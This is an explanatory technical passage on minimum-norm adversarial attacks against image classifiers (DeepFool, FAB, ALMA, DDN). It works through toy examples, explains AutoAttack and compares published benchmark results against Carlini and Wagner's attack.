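DeepFool picks the class with the smallest estimated distance and moves that far in the direction that lowers the lead fastest. This class may not be the one with the second-highest logit. In the toy problem, the lead over the wrong class is 2 and its gradient has length 5, so the boundary is 0.4 away. If the lead over a third class were only 1 but its gradient had length 2, that boundary would be 0.5 away, so DeepFool would still move toward the first class's boundary.

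On a real network the lead does not fall at a constant rate, so the first step may stop short of the boundary. DeepFool repeats the calculation from each new point until the prediction changes. It then multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to make sure it crosses the boundary, which gives a length of 0.408 on the toy problem.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call DeepFool greedy. Each step takes the shortest path from the current point to the estimated boundary, without considering how far that point is from the original image. Its advantage is speed. On one MNIST network, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image and Szegedy and colleagues' attack took over four seconds, yet DeepFool's perturbations were about 20% shorter on average.

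### One iteration of FAB

Croce and Hein keep DeepFool's choice of the nearest class boundary and change most of what follows. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Estimate the distance from the current point to the boundary with each wrong class, and approximate the nearest boundary as flat.
2. Find two points on this flat boundary: the one closest to the current point and the one closest to the original image.
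3. Go slightly past both points, take a weighted average of the results, and clip it to the valid pixel range.
4. If the network misclassifies the new point, save it if it is the closest to the original so far. Then shrink its perturbation to 0.9 of its length and start the next iteration from there.

In step 2, FAB projects onto the flat boundary exactly, finding the closest point on it within the pixel limits. DeepFool, as Croce and Hein describe it, ignores the limits and clips afterwards, which can move the point off the boundary. In the toy problem, if the second pixel can rise by only 0.2, clipping turns the unrestricted projection (0.24, 0.32) into (0.24, 0.2). The margin there is still 0.48, and each further step removes only 36% of what remains. FAB's projection reaches the true minimum, (0.4, 0.2), in one step. The calculation takes about as long as sorting the pixels, much less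 than a pass through a large network. If no valid image lies on the flat boundary, FAB moves to the corner of the pixel range closest to the boundary.

The weight in step 3 depends on two distances. Let d be the distance from the current point to the flat boundary and d₀ the distance from the original image to it. The projection from the original gets the weight

α = min(d / (d + d₀), α_max)

and the projection from the current point gets 1 − α. The second projection pulls the search back towards the original image, but FAB can't rely on it much. The flat approximation comes from the gradient at the current point, so it may be badly wrong near a projection that lies far away. When the current point is almost on the boundary, d is small and the search stays where it is. The cap α_max, usually 0.1, limits the pull to a tenth of the total weight.

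Going past the boundary in step 3 helps the attack cross it sooner. Croce and Hein lengthen both moves by 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes, they lengthen the moves by 30% and lower the cap to 0.05. FAB has no step size to tune, as they say, but these two settings changed with the dataset. The factor of 0.9 in step 4 stayed the same.

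### The toy problem

With the standard settings, FAB almost solves the toy problem in two iterations:

| Stage | Length | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.42 | −0.1 |
| Step back | 0.378 | 0.11 |
| Second step | 0.4021 | −0.0104 |
| Final search | 0.4 | 0 |

In the first iteration, the current point is the original image, so both projections are the same point, at distance 0.4. Lengthening the move by 5% reaches a point at distance 0.42, which the classifier misclassifies. The step back then multiplies this distance by 0.9.

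The boundary is 0.022 away from the current point, 0.378, and 0.4 away from the original, so α is 0.022/0.422, or about 0.052. Steps 5% longer than these distances end at 0.4011 and 0.42, respectively, and the weighted average of these endpoints is 0.4021. Later iterations land at about 0.403, so 0.4021 remains the best result.

The final search runs once, after the last iteration. FAB estimates where the margin reaches zero on the straight line from the best adversarial image to the original, assuming that the margin changes at a constant rate along it. Here the margin is −0.0104 at the adversarial image and 2 at the original, so the crossing is 0.0104/2.0104, or about 0.5%, of the way back. On a real network the estimate is inexact, so FAB makes three estimates, and each new point replaces whichever end of the line lies on the same side of the boundary. This takes only three forward passes.

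Croce and Hein's printed formula for this search has a sign error. Its denominator adds the two margins instead of subtracting one from the other, so the formula would move the toy perturbation outwards, to 0.404.

DDN needed 92 iterations to reach 0.4002 on the same problem, but the comparison favors FAB because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, which makes FAB's approximation exact for the whole boundary.

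### What curvature changes

On a curved boundary the gradient changes from point to point, and the direction that looks best at the original image may not lead to the closest adversarial example. Suppose that the margin is

margin = 1 − 2a − 4ab

and that neither pixel is near its limit. The second pixel matters only once the first has changed. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is about (0.362, 0.190), with length 0.409.

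At the original image, the gradient of the margin is (−2, 0), so changing the second pixel appears to have no effect. DeepFool therefore changes only the first pixel and stops when it reaches the boundary at (0.5, 0). Multiplying the perturbation by 1.02 gives it a length of 0.51, which is 25% too long.

FAB also begins by changing only the first pixel. Its first step lands at (0.525, 0), and the step back takes it to (0.4725, 0). But it now computes a new gradient, which is (−2, −1.89), so the second pixel matters almost as much as the first. The search turns towards it over the following iterations:

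| Iteration | Perturbation | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.525, 0) | 0.525 |
| 2 | (0.477, 0.027) | 0.478 |
| 3 | (0.446, 0.067) | 0.451 |
| 5 | (0.410, 0.118) | 0.426 |
| 10 | (0.379, 0.169) | 0.415 |

The network misclassifies all of these points. After ten iterations the perturbation is 1.4% too long. The final search looks along the same line for the boundary, which is at 0.410.

The second iteration also shows why α has to be small. The projection from the original image onto the new flat boundary is (0.264, 0.250), with length 0.363. That is shorter than the true minimum, so it can't be adversarial, and the margin there is 0.21. Moving all the way to this point would have left FAB well short of the boundary. With a weight of 0.052, the projection still helps by shortening the second perturbation from 0.488 to 0.478.

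Most of FAB's improvement over DeepFool in this example comes from continuing to search after finding the first adversarial example. The step back returns the search to just inside the boundary, where a new gradient gives a new search direction. Repeating this lets FAB follow the boundary towards the original image.

FAB can still converge to a part of the boundary that isn't the closest, so Croce and Hein offer random restarts. The first run starts at the original image, and each later run starts at a random point around it, normally half as far away as the closest adversarial example found so far. Many of their results come from 100 runs of 100 iterations each.

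### Which changes matter

Croce and Hein tested some of these changes separately, but only for L-infinity attacks on the L-infinity-trained MNIST network. Adding the weighted average to DeepFool's scheme lowered the robust accuracy curve even without the step back. With the step back included, a cap of 0.1 gave better results than a cap of zero, which removes the pull towards the original. This held both for a single run and for 100 restarts.

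FAB lowered accuracy much more than DeepFool only for larger perturbations. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, the network kept 93.9% accuracy under DeepFool, 91.2% under one run of FAB and 88.5% under FAB with 100 restarts. At 0.35, accuracy was 89.8%, 48.7% and 23.8%, respectively.

Croce and Hein report no separate results for the exact projection, the extra 5% or the final search, so the contribution of each is unknown. On their regularly trained CIFAR-10 network, with L2 perturbations of length up to 0.4, DeepFool reduced accuracy to 20.8% and one run of FAB reduced it to 9.6%. The step back probably explains much of this gap, as it does in the curved example, but they did not test it separately for L2.

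### Cost and the targeted variant

An ordinary backward pass gives the gradient of only one number, so with ten classes the standard form of FAB takes about 1,000 backward passes for 100 iterations. Both the number of passes and the memory needed grow with the number of classes. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and 1,000 classes, the gradients contain about 150 million numbers and take up 0.6 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic, so attacking a batch of images at once soon becomes impractical.

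For such datasets, Croce and Hein propose a targeted variant, which fixes one wrong class in advance and projects only onto the boundary between that class and the true one. It therefore needs only one gradient per iteration, however many classes there are. Despite the name, misclassification into any wrong class counts as a success. The first run targets the wrong class with the highest logit at the original image, and each restart targets the class with the next highest logit.

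The variant saves a lot of computation per iteration but usually needs several runs. In Rony, Granger and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, the version with 100 iterations took 1,810 forward and 900 backward passes, which is consistent with running 100 iterations for each of nine target classes. So "FAB with 100 iterations" can mean about 1,200 passes on CIFAR-10 and about 2,700 on ImageNet.

Targeting one class at a time can also give better results. FAB's standard form moves toward the boundary that looks closest under the linear approximation, which may not be the closest one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compares the standard form, using five restarts, with the targeted variant, using nine target classes. The targeted variant reduced accuracy further on 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 networks. Five of these networks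 were L2-trained, and on them it was better by 0.06 to 0.95 percentage points. On MNIST, the standard form was better on eight of nine networks, all in L-infinity tests.

It's hard to say which version had the larger budget in this comparison, because it depends on how backward passes are counted. If each class gradient counts as a backward pass, the standard version used about 6,000 passes per image and the targeted version about 2,700. If one backward pass covers all the classes, as in Croce and Hein's count, the standard version used about 1,500.

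### FAB in AutoAttack

The same paper introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks for testing defences without tuning. Two are versions of APGD, one using cross-entropy and one that targets nine classes in turn. The third is the targeted variant of FAB, with nine target classes and 100 iterations for each. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and uses no gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds within a chosen budget ε.

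FAB is the only minimum-norm attack in the set. Croce and Hein included it for variety, because attacks that work differently may succeed on different images. The scale of the logits can cause attacks that use cross-entropy to fail, but FAB does not depend on it. In an L-infinity test on one CIFAR-10 network, FAB was the strongest single attack, leaving 31.2% accuracy, while all four attacks together left 29.4%.

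The version of AutoAttack for defences that add randomness to the network leaves out FAB, because FAB returns images so close to the decision boundary that a small random change in the network is likely to undo the misclassification.

Even in the original paper, FAB did not measurably improve the ensemble's L2 results. On all six L2-trained networks, five for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, targeted APGD alone reduced accuracy to the same level as the whole ensemble. FAB alone left accuracy only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points higher, but it also needs three passes per iteration, while targeted APGD needs two.

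FAB nevertheless stayed in AutoAttack as the ensemble became a standard test. The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack to rank more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The code documentation, *auto-attack*, lists FAB among the four attacks. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) say the standard version runs the two forms of APGD first, then targeted FAB, then Square Attack. Each attack receives only the images on which the earlier ones failed.

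Melis and colleagues also measured what each stage adds. They attacked three adversarially trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with L2 perturbations of length up to 0.5. Adding FAB after the two forms of APGD did not change the success rate on any network, but it more than doubled the number of queries. On one network, the average per image rose from 1,709 to 3,969.

This is good evidence that FAB adds little for the compute it uses as the third stage of an L2 test on such networks, but much weaker evidence about FAB as a minimum-norm attack. FAB ran only on the images that neither form of APGD had broken, and AutoAttack checks only whether a perturbation fits within ε. A shorter perturbation on an image that APGD had already broken would not have counted.

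## ALMA: a penalty whose weight adapts during the attack

Like Carlini and Wagner's attack, ALMA (Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks) minimises distance plus a weighted penalty, but it adjusts the weight at every iteration of a single run. DDN and FAB avoid the weight by using norm-specific operations, such as rescaling to a sphere or projecting onto a flat boundary. Rony, Granger and colleagues wanted an attack about as fast as these that could also minimise other distances, including measures of perceived colour difference.

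### The augmented Lagrangian method

The method, which Hestenes and Powell proposed in 1969, fixes a weakness of smooth penalties. As the toy problem showed, minimising the squared length plus c times the squared margin always gives a point slightly short of the boundary, because the gradient of the squared penalty is zero there.

Adding a third term, 0.16 times the margin, fixes this. At the boundary, the new term pushes outwards with strength 0.16 × 5 = 0.8, which balances the inward pull of the squared length, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The minimiser is then exactly 0.4 for any positive c, so c doesn't have to be very large and the objective doesn't become ill-conditioned. The attack has to find 0.16, the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, and it estimates this value from the penalty itself.

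In general, the method minimises an objective g(x) subject to a constraint h(x) < 0. It uses a penalty function P(m, ρ, μ), where m is the current value of h(x). The multiplier μ is the slope of P at m = 0. The penalty parameter ρ controls how quickly the slope rises when the constraint is violated and falls when it is satisfied. The method repeats three steps:

1. Keep μ and ρ fixed and approximately minimise g(x) + P(h(x), ρ, μ), starting from the previous solution.
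2. Replace μ with the slope of P at the point just reached.
3. If the constraint has not improved enough since the last round, multiply ρ by a fixed factor, typically between 2 and 100.

The first step is called the inner minimisation. At its solution, the gradients of the objective and the penalty cancel. The penalty's gradient scales with the slope of P, so a linear penalty would need a weight equal to that slope to balance the objective at the same point. The slope is above μ if the constraint is violated and below μ if it is satisfied, so the second step raises the multiplier in the first case and lowers it in the second.

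ALMA uses a penalty function that Kort and Bertsekas published in 1976:

P(m, ρ, μ) = μm + μρm² + ρ²m³/6 if m ≥ 0

P(m, ρ, μ) = μm / (1 − ρm) if m < 0

The penalty's slope is μ + 2μρm + ρ²m²/2 on the first branch and μ/(1 − ρm)² on the second. Both equal μ at m = 0.

### The toy problem

Take the squared length as the objective, the plain margin 2 − 3a − 4b as the constraint, and start with μ = ρ = 1. If every inner minimisation is exact, the standard method goes like this:

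| Round | Multiplier μ | Length of the minimiser | Margin | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.606 | −1.031 | 0.242 |
| 2 | 0.242 | 0.436 | −0.179 | 0.174 |
| 3 | 0.174 | 0.407 | −0.035 | 0.163 |
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.4014 | −0.007 | 0.1606 |
| 5 | 0.1606 | 0.4003 | −0.0014 | 0.1601 |

The multiplier can only settle where the slope of P equals μ, which happens only at a margin of zero. The boundary is at distance 0.4, and the forces balance there only if μ = 0.16. Starting too low also works: from 0.01, the multiplier rises to 0.123 after one round and 0.152 after two. (If the objective were the length instead of its square, the multiplier would settle at 0.2.)

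This is the same 0.16 that Carlini and Wagner's attack brackets by rerunning the whole descent with different weights. On the toy problem, any weight above 0.16 works for Carlini and Wagner's penalty. But ALMA's penalty is smooth and keeps decreasing as the margin becomes more negative, so ALMA depends on the multiplier converging. With μ = 1, the minimiser is 52% too long.

### Why the standard form is too slow

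Each round of the standard method contains a full minimisation, which takes many gradient steps on a neural network. Carlini and Wagner's descents often needed several hundred. Five rounds could easily use thousands of iterations, whereas DDN needs 100 for its whole run. The inner minimisation also needs a stopping rule. Rony, Granger and colleagues note that a good rule is hard to design and would make the total number of iterations unpredictable.

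ALMA therefore merges the two loops, updating the multiplier and taking one gradient step on the image in every iteration. Others also do this when exact minimisation takes too much computation. In *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) analyse a single-step version with a quadratic penalty and constant settings. This version converges to any local solution that meets some standard conditions if it starts close to that solution, the penalty parameter is large enough and the steps are small enough.

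That is encouraging for ALMA but is not a guarantee. The proof doesn't cover ALMA's penalty, changing step size or momentum, and many networks are not smooth enough for it to apply. The result is also local, so even if it did apply, ALMA could still converge to a distant part of the boundary.

### One iteration

Rony (2023), in *Optimization Problems for Deep Neural Networks*, a thesis that reprints the ALMA paper, lists the algorithm. The attack starts at the original image, with μ = ρ = 1, and each iteration has six steps:

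1. Run the network on the current image and compute a scaled margin, called DLR⁺.
2. Compute the slope of P at this value, which gives a new estimate of the multiplier.
3. Set μ to α times its old value plus 1 − α times the new estimate, and keep it between 10⁻⁶ and 10¹².
4. Compute the gradient of the distance plus the penalty, using the updated μ.
5. Take a step against this gradient and clip each pixel to the range from 0 to 1.
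6. After every tenth iteration, decide whether to raise ρ.

The attack returns the misclassified image closest to the original.

### The scaled margin

Because the plain margin depends on the scale of the logits, ALMA uses a slightly modified version of the difference of logits ratio, which Croce and Hein had introduced for APGD:

DLR⁺ = (logit of the true class − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

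DLR⁺ is negative when the network misclassifies the image, and its maximum is 1. If the true class has logit 6 and the other two classes have 4 and 2, DLR⁺ is (6 − 4)/(6 − 2) = 0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 doesn't change this value. The formula needs at least three classes, so the toy problem has to use the plain margin.

Away from the boundary, the denominator lets the attack reduce DLR⁺ partly by lowering the third logit instead of the margin. If that logit fell from 2 to −2, DLR⁺ would drop to 0.25 even though the margin would still be 2. At the boundary the numerator is zero, so changes in the denominator have no effect, and the gradient of DLR⁺ points in the same direction as the gradient of the plain margin. The scaling can therefore change the path the attack takes, but it doesn't change the smallest adversarial perturbation.

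DLR⁺ also doesn't remove the need to adapt μ. If DLR⁺ falls linearly from 1 at the image to 0 at a boundary a distance d away, minimizing the squared length requires a multiplier μ of 2d², which is 0.02 for an image at distance 0.1 and 8 for an image at distance 2.

### The moving average

Without step 3's averaging, the multiplier can grow very quickly. With ρ = 1 and DLR⁺ at its maximum of 1, each update would turn μ into 3μ + 0.5. If DLR⁺ stayed there for ten iterations, μ would rise from 1 to about 74,000. With averaging at α = 0.9, it would rise only to about 7.5, because each new estimate gets a weight of 0.1. On a real image, DLR⁺ should start to fall well before the tenth iteration, but the multiplier may already be much too large by then. The penalty then dominates the gradient and pushes the image far past the boundary.

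Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien describe similar oscillations in simpler Lagrangian methods, where the search repeatedly moves in and out of the permitted region. Their single-step version also updates the multiplier as a weighted average of the old value and a new estimate. The weight on the new estimate is the multiplier's step size divided by the penalty parameter. So α = 0.9 means taking a tenth of the usual multiplier step, which is a common way to stabilize a search.

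To illustrate the effect, Rony, Granger and colleagues attacked one MNIST digit for 1,000 iterations on a regularly trained network. Without averaging, the multiplier kept spiking and the perturbation grew with it. The best adversarial example had a norm of 2.13. With α = 0.9, the multiplier had one much smaller spike near the start and then settled, and the norm was 1.71, about 20% lower. The run without averaging reached smaller perturbations than the other run in some iterations, but its multiplier was rising then, which indicates that the network still classified the image correctly.

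One image is enough to show that the spikes happen and that averaging can remove them. But the 20% reduction in perturbation length may be unusually large or small, so the reduction across a whole test set could differ. The example also doesn't establish whether 0.9 is the best value, or how the multiplier behaves on adversarially trained networks, where the boundary is usually further away.

### The penalty function and its parameter

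ALMA raises ρ only until it finds its first adversarial example, after which ρ stays fixed. At each check before then, it multiplies ρ by 1.2 if DLR⁺ is still above 95% of its value ten iterations earlier. This factor is small for an augmented Lagrangian method because the checks are frequent.

Rony explains that a higher ρ helps the attack find an adversarial example but generally makes the final perturbation longer. The perturbation is probably longer because the attack's first steps are greedy, as Carlini and Wagner saw with large weights.

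This also explains the choice of penalty function. In an earlier numerical comparison by Birgin and colleagues, PHRQuad was more robust than the function ALMA uses. But its slope is smaller, so the multiplier rose more slowly when Rony, Granger and colleagues tried it. The attack then went longer without finding an adversarial example, which triggered increases in ρ. They wanted a function with an "aggressive" slope, so that the attack could rely mainly on μ and keep ρ low. When μ, ρ and m are all 1, the classic quadratic version updates a violated constraint's multiplier to μ + ρm = 2, while ALMA's function updates it to 3.5.

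The multiplier falls more slowly than it rises. If DLR⁺ is −0.1 and ρ is 1, the new estimate is only 17% below the old multiplier, and averaging makes the actual drop even smaller. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, extended ALMA to networks that classify every pixel. In the formula for negative DLR⁺, they replaced ρ in the denominator with the larger of ρ and 1, so that multipliers fall faster when ρ is below 1. This change would make no difference in the original attack, where ρ starts at 1 and never decreases.

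In their extension, each pixel has its own misclassification constraint, so one large street scene has more than two million. Carlini and Wagner's search can't handle this because it adjusts only one weight. An augmented Lagrangian attack can give each constraint its own multiplier and update them all at once.

### Step size and optimiser

ALMA chooses its initial step size separately for each image. It computes the gradient of DLR⁺ at the original image and searches for the step size at which one step along this gradient produces a perturbation of a chosen size ε. Setting ε to a tenth of the expected final distance usually works well. For L2, the search only measures distances, so it needs no further passes through the network.

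The actual first step may be longer than ε, because the attack moves along the gradient of the whole objective, in which the slope of P multiplies the gradient of DLR⁺. If DLR⁺ is 1 at the start and α is 0.9, that slope is 4.25, so the plain gradient descent in the printed algorithm would take a first step of about 4ε.

The step size stays constant until the attack finds its first adversarial example, then decays exponentially, reaching a hundredth of its initial value in the last iteration. This schedule is meant to let the attack explore with large steps before refining the example it finds with smaller ones.

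The real attack replaces plain gradient descent with RMSProp plus momentum. RMSProp divides each pixel's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient, which evens out steps between pixels with large and small gradients. The average normally starts at zero, which makes the first divisor very small and the first step very large. ALMA starts the average at 1 to prevent this. It also clips pixels after each step despite using momentum, a combination that Carlini and Wagner avoided.

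### Why 100 iterations can be too few

ALMA has to find an adversarial example, bring the multiplier to the right value and shorten the perturbation. These tasks overlap, but each takes time.

The multiplier falls slowly. If DLR⁺ stays at −0.1 and ρ at 1, falling from 1 to 0.16 takes about 105 iterations with α = 0.9 and about 20 with α = 0.5. Rony, Granger and colleagues accordingly used 0.5 for runs of 100 iterations and 0.9 for runs of 1,000. The lower value makes the multiplier adapt faster but protects less against spikes. In the earlier example with DLR⁺ fixed at 1, ten iterations with α = 0.5 would take the multiplier to about 1,280.

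A short run also leaves less room to refine the perturbation. If the attack first succeeds at iteration 10, the remaining step sizes add up to about 20 times the initial one in a run of 100 iterations, and about 210 times in a run of 1,000. If it first succeeds at iteration 80 of 100, they add up to about 5 times the initial one. This is likely to affect images far from the boundary most, because they tend to need more iterations before the first success and a larger correction afterwards. On four MNIST networks, three of them adversarially trained, ALMA's average median distance was 2.38 with 100 iterations and 1.61 with 1,000.

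### Settings that remain

ALMA removes the search for a penalty weight but introduces several settings of its own. Rony, Granger and colleagues used these values:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Weight of the old multiplier, α | 0.5 for 100 iterations, 0.9 for 1,000 |
| Size of the trial step, ε | one value for each type of distance |
| Initial μ and ρ | 1 and 1 |
| Limits on μ | 10⁻⁶ and 10¹² |
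| Iterations between checks of ρ | 10 |
| Required fall in DLR⁺ between checks | 5% |
| Factor for raising ρ | 1.2 |
| Final step size | 1/100 of the initial one |

RMSProp and momentum each add a coefficient, and the user also has to choose the number of iterations.

Only α and ε varied between tests, and neither depended on the dataset or network. This makes ALMA easier to use than a short run of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which needed a new learning rate and starting weight for each dataset. But a single ε for L2 can't be a tenth of the final distance on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, since MNIST needs perturbations several times longer. Someone testing a new network with only 100 iterations may therefore get shorter perturbations by trying a few values of ε first.

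## DDN and FAB each tested against Carlini and Wagner

DDN found perturbations about as short as those from Carlini and Wagner's attack, with several hundred times less computation. Most of FAB's large average lead over Carlini and Wagner's attack comes from a single network, and much of the rest comes from restarts. Croce and Hein did not test FAB against DDN, so the two papers don't show which attack is stronger.

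### DDN on regularly trained networks

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, plus 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images that the network classified correctly. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 they trained small networks of the same design as Carlini and Wagner's. For ImageNet they used Inception V3, a standard pre-trained network. Carlini and Wagner's attack ran with its usual nine search steps of up to 10,000 iterations and with early stopping. The untargeted results were:

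| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Median distance | Gradients per image | Seconds for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 1.4121 | 54,007 | 857 |
| MNIST | DDN, 100 iterations | 100% | 1.4506 | 100 | 1.5 |
| MNIST | DDN, 1,000 iterations | 100% | 1.4342 | 1,000 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 0.1453 | 36,009 | 1,793 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 100 iterations | 100% | 0.1333 | 100 | 4.7 |
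| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 1,000 iterations | 100% | 0.1317 | 1,000 | 48 |
| ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 0.3980 | 21,309 | 127,756 |
| ImageNet | DDN, 100 iterations | 99.6% | 0.3227 | 100 | 594 |
| ImageNet | DDN, 1,000 iterations | 100% | 0.3188 | 1,000 | 5,934 |

With 100 iterations, DDN's median perturbation was 3% larger than Carlini and Wagner's on MNIST, 8% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 19% smaller on ImageNet. The mean perturbations on CIFAR-10 were closer (0.1503 for DDN and 0.1543 for Carlini and Wagner), which suggests that DDN gained less on the harder images.

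When Rony, Hafemann and colleagues limited Carlini and Wagner's attack to 100 iterations, DDN beat it on every dataset. The better of the two short Carlini and Wagner versions had a median of 1.64 on MNIST, 0.154 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. The budgets were not quite equal, because the short runs could also stop early. On ImageNet, the single run of 100 iterations used only 48 gradients on average. It had stopped making progress by then, so the rest of the budget might not have helped much.

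Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) got a similar result in *Walking on the Edge*, on networks they chose themselves. They gave each attack 100 gradients, tried several settings for Carlini and Wagner's attack and used DDN's default settings. On CIFAR-10, DDN's mean distance was 0.20, against 0.56 for five short runs of Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.38 for one long run, which also failed on 3% of images. On ImageNet, the respective means were 0.28, 1.37 and 1.87. Zhang and colleagues were introducing a third attack, so they had no obvious reason to favour DDN. DDN's advantage at 100 gradients is therefore well supported, at least for regularly trained networks.

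DeepFool also did surprisingly well on ImageNet in Rony, Hafemann and colleagues' test. Its median perturbation was 0.2655, shorter than DDN's, after an average of only 41 gradients. It failed on 1.5% of images, which the median counts as long perturbations. DeepFool was weaker on the other datasets, with a median of 0.1497 on CIFAR-10 and a success rate of only 75.4% on MNIST. Its ImageNet lead over DDN may have more to do with rounding than with the attacks.

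### What rounding costs DDN

DDN was solving a harder problem than the other attacks, because only DDN had to round its images to 8-bit values.

Zhang and colleagues ran DDN for 100 iterations with and without rounding:

| Dataset | Mean distance, rounded | Mean distance, unrounded |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.28 |

They also worked out why the cost depends on image size. If the pixel changes are large compared with one level, rounding shifts each value by a random amount of up to half a level. For an image with n values, this adds on average

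n / (12 × 255²)

to the perturbation's squared length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the addition is about 0.0039. A perturbation of length 0.20 then grows to √(0.04 + 0.0039), or 0.21, which matches the measurement. MNIST images have fewer values and need much longer perturbations, so the effect disappears. The formula no longer applies on ImageNet, where most changes are smaller than one level and rounding erases many of them.

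If rounding lengthened DDN's ImageNet perturbations by the same proportion in Rony, Hafemann and colleagues' test, the median without rounding would be about 0.21 instead of 0.32. That would put DDN ahead of DeepFool. It would also increase DDN's lead over Carlini and Wagner's attack, so rounding can't be the reason for that lead.

Rounding may explain why DDN did slightly worse in targeted attacks on the small CIFAR-10 network. Averaged over all nine wrong classes, the mean distance was 0.2798 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.2867 for DDN with 1,000 iterations. Subtracting 0.0039 for rounding from the square of DDN's mean distance gives a distance of 0.280, about the same as Carlini and Wagner's. On MNIST, the targeted means were almost equal, at 1.948 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1.951 for DDN.

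The targeted results also suggest that part of DDN's untargeted lead on CIFAR-10 may come from comparing it with a weaker form of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Carlini and Wagner did not consider untargeted attacks in their paper, and they describe an untargeted attack as a substitute that takes less computation but is often less accurate than attacking every wrong class and keeping the closest result. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues used the untargeted form, and DDN's median perturbation was 8% shorter. With the target class fixed, on the same network, DDN had no lead. Attacking every wrong class would, however, take about nine times as much computation as the untargeted form.

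The targeted ImageNet comparison is less reliable. DDN's mean was 1.03 with 100 iterations and 0.84 with 1,000, against 0.96 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. But Rony, Hafemann and colleagues copied the 0.96 from Carlini and Wagner's paper instead of rerunning the attack. Both groups chose 100 target classes at random, so the images and targets probably differed.

### Tuning Carlini and Wagner's attack

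Rony, Hafemann and colleagues tuned only the short versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The full version and DDN each kept the same settings on all three datasets. This is a fair test of how the attacks perform without tuning, but weaker evidence of how small the perturbations could be if someone tuned both.

In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) tested both attacks after a large search over settings. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, they tried 96 combinations of settings on each network, with five repetitions, on 1,000 images. Like Zhang and colleagues, they were introducing their own attack.

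Their ImageNet results reverse the order in the DDN paper. On a regularly trained ResNet-50, the median distance was 0.14 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.24 for DDN. In targeted attacks, the medians were 0.44 and 0.64. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues attacked a different network, so tuning may not be the whole explanation. If DDN rounded its images here too, that would also have put it at a large disadvantage at such short distances.

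Still, Brendel and colleagues found that Carlini and Wagner's attack depends heavily on its learning rate. A rate ten times too high or too low made its results almost 50% worse, and using one setting for all networks instead of tuning for each made them 16% worse. Tuning could therefore plausibly remove DDN's 19% lead on ImageNet. But few people would try 96 combinations on every network they test, so DDN has the advantage of not needing tuning.

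### DDN on adversarially trained networks

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues also compared the attacks while testing DDN as a training method. On CIFAR-10, they attacked three Wide ResNets, all much larger than the network in their main test. One was trained normally, one was Madry and colleagues' network, trained against L-infinity attacks, and one was trained on L2 adversarial examples generated by DDN. They ran DDN for 1,000 iterations and used the full version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The last column below uses the shortest perturbation that DDN, Carlini and Wagner's attack or DeepFool found for each image.

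| CIFAR-10 network | Carlini and Wagner, median | DDN, median | Best of three attacks, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly trained | 0.1273 | 0.1370 | 0.1222 |
| Madry's, L-infinity-trained | 0.6050 | 0.5876 | 0.5804 |
| DDN-trained | 0.8254 | 0.8177 | 0.8151 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack was 7% better on the regularly trained Wide ResNet, but DDN was 8% better on the smaller regularly trained network. So even with the same dataset and kind of training, which attack does better can depend on the network. Rounding probably accounts for much of DDN's deficit on the Wide ResNet, since Zhang and colleagues found that it made results about 5% worse at a somewhat longer distance.

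DDN was 3% better on Madry's network and 1% better on the DDN-trained one. Rounding hardly matters, because by the formula above it should lengthen a perturbation of 0.59 by only 0.6%. Tuning doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Brendel and colleagues ran their tuned version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on Madry's network and got a median of 0.75, against 0.73 for DDN. This is decent evidence that DDN has a small advantage on that network.

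On an MNIST network that Rony, Hafemann and colleagues trained with DDN, the medians were 2.61 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 2.58 for DDN. DDN was slightly ahead on both networks trained with it, although training on DDN's examples might be expected to make a network resist DDN better than other attacks.

These differences barely affect robust accuracy. With perturbations of length up to 0.5, Madry's network kept 57.1% accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 56.9% under DDN. The DDN-trained network kept 67.9% and 68.0%, respectively. Taking the best of three attacks on each image lowered these figures to 56.1% and 67.6%, so each attack missed some perturbations that another found. If time allows, running both attacks is better than running only one.

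DeepFool did well on ImageNet but was far behind on all three Wide ResNets. Its median was 0.42 on the regularly trained network, more than three times Carlini and Wagner's, and 0.96 and 1.12 on the adversarially trained ones.

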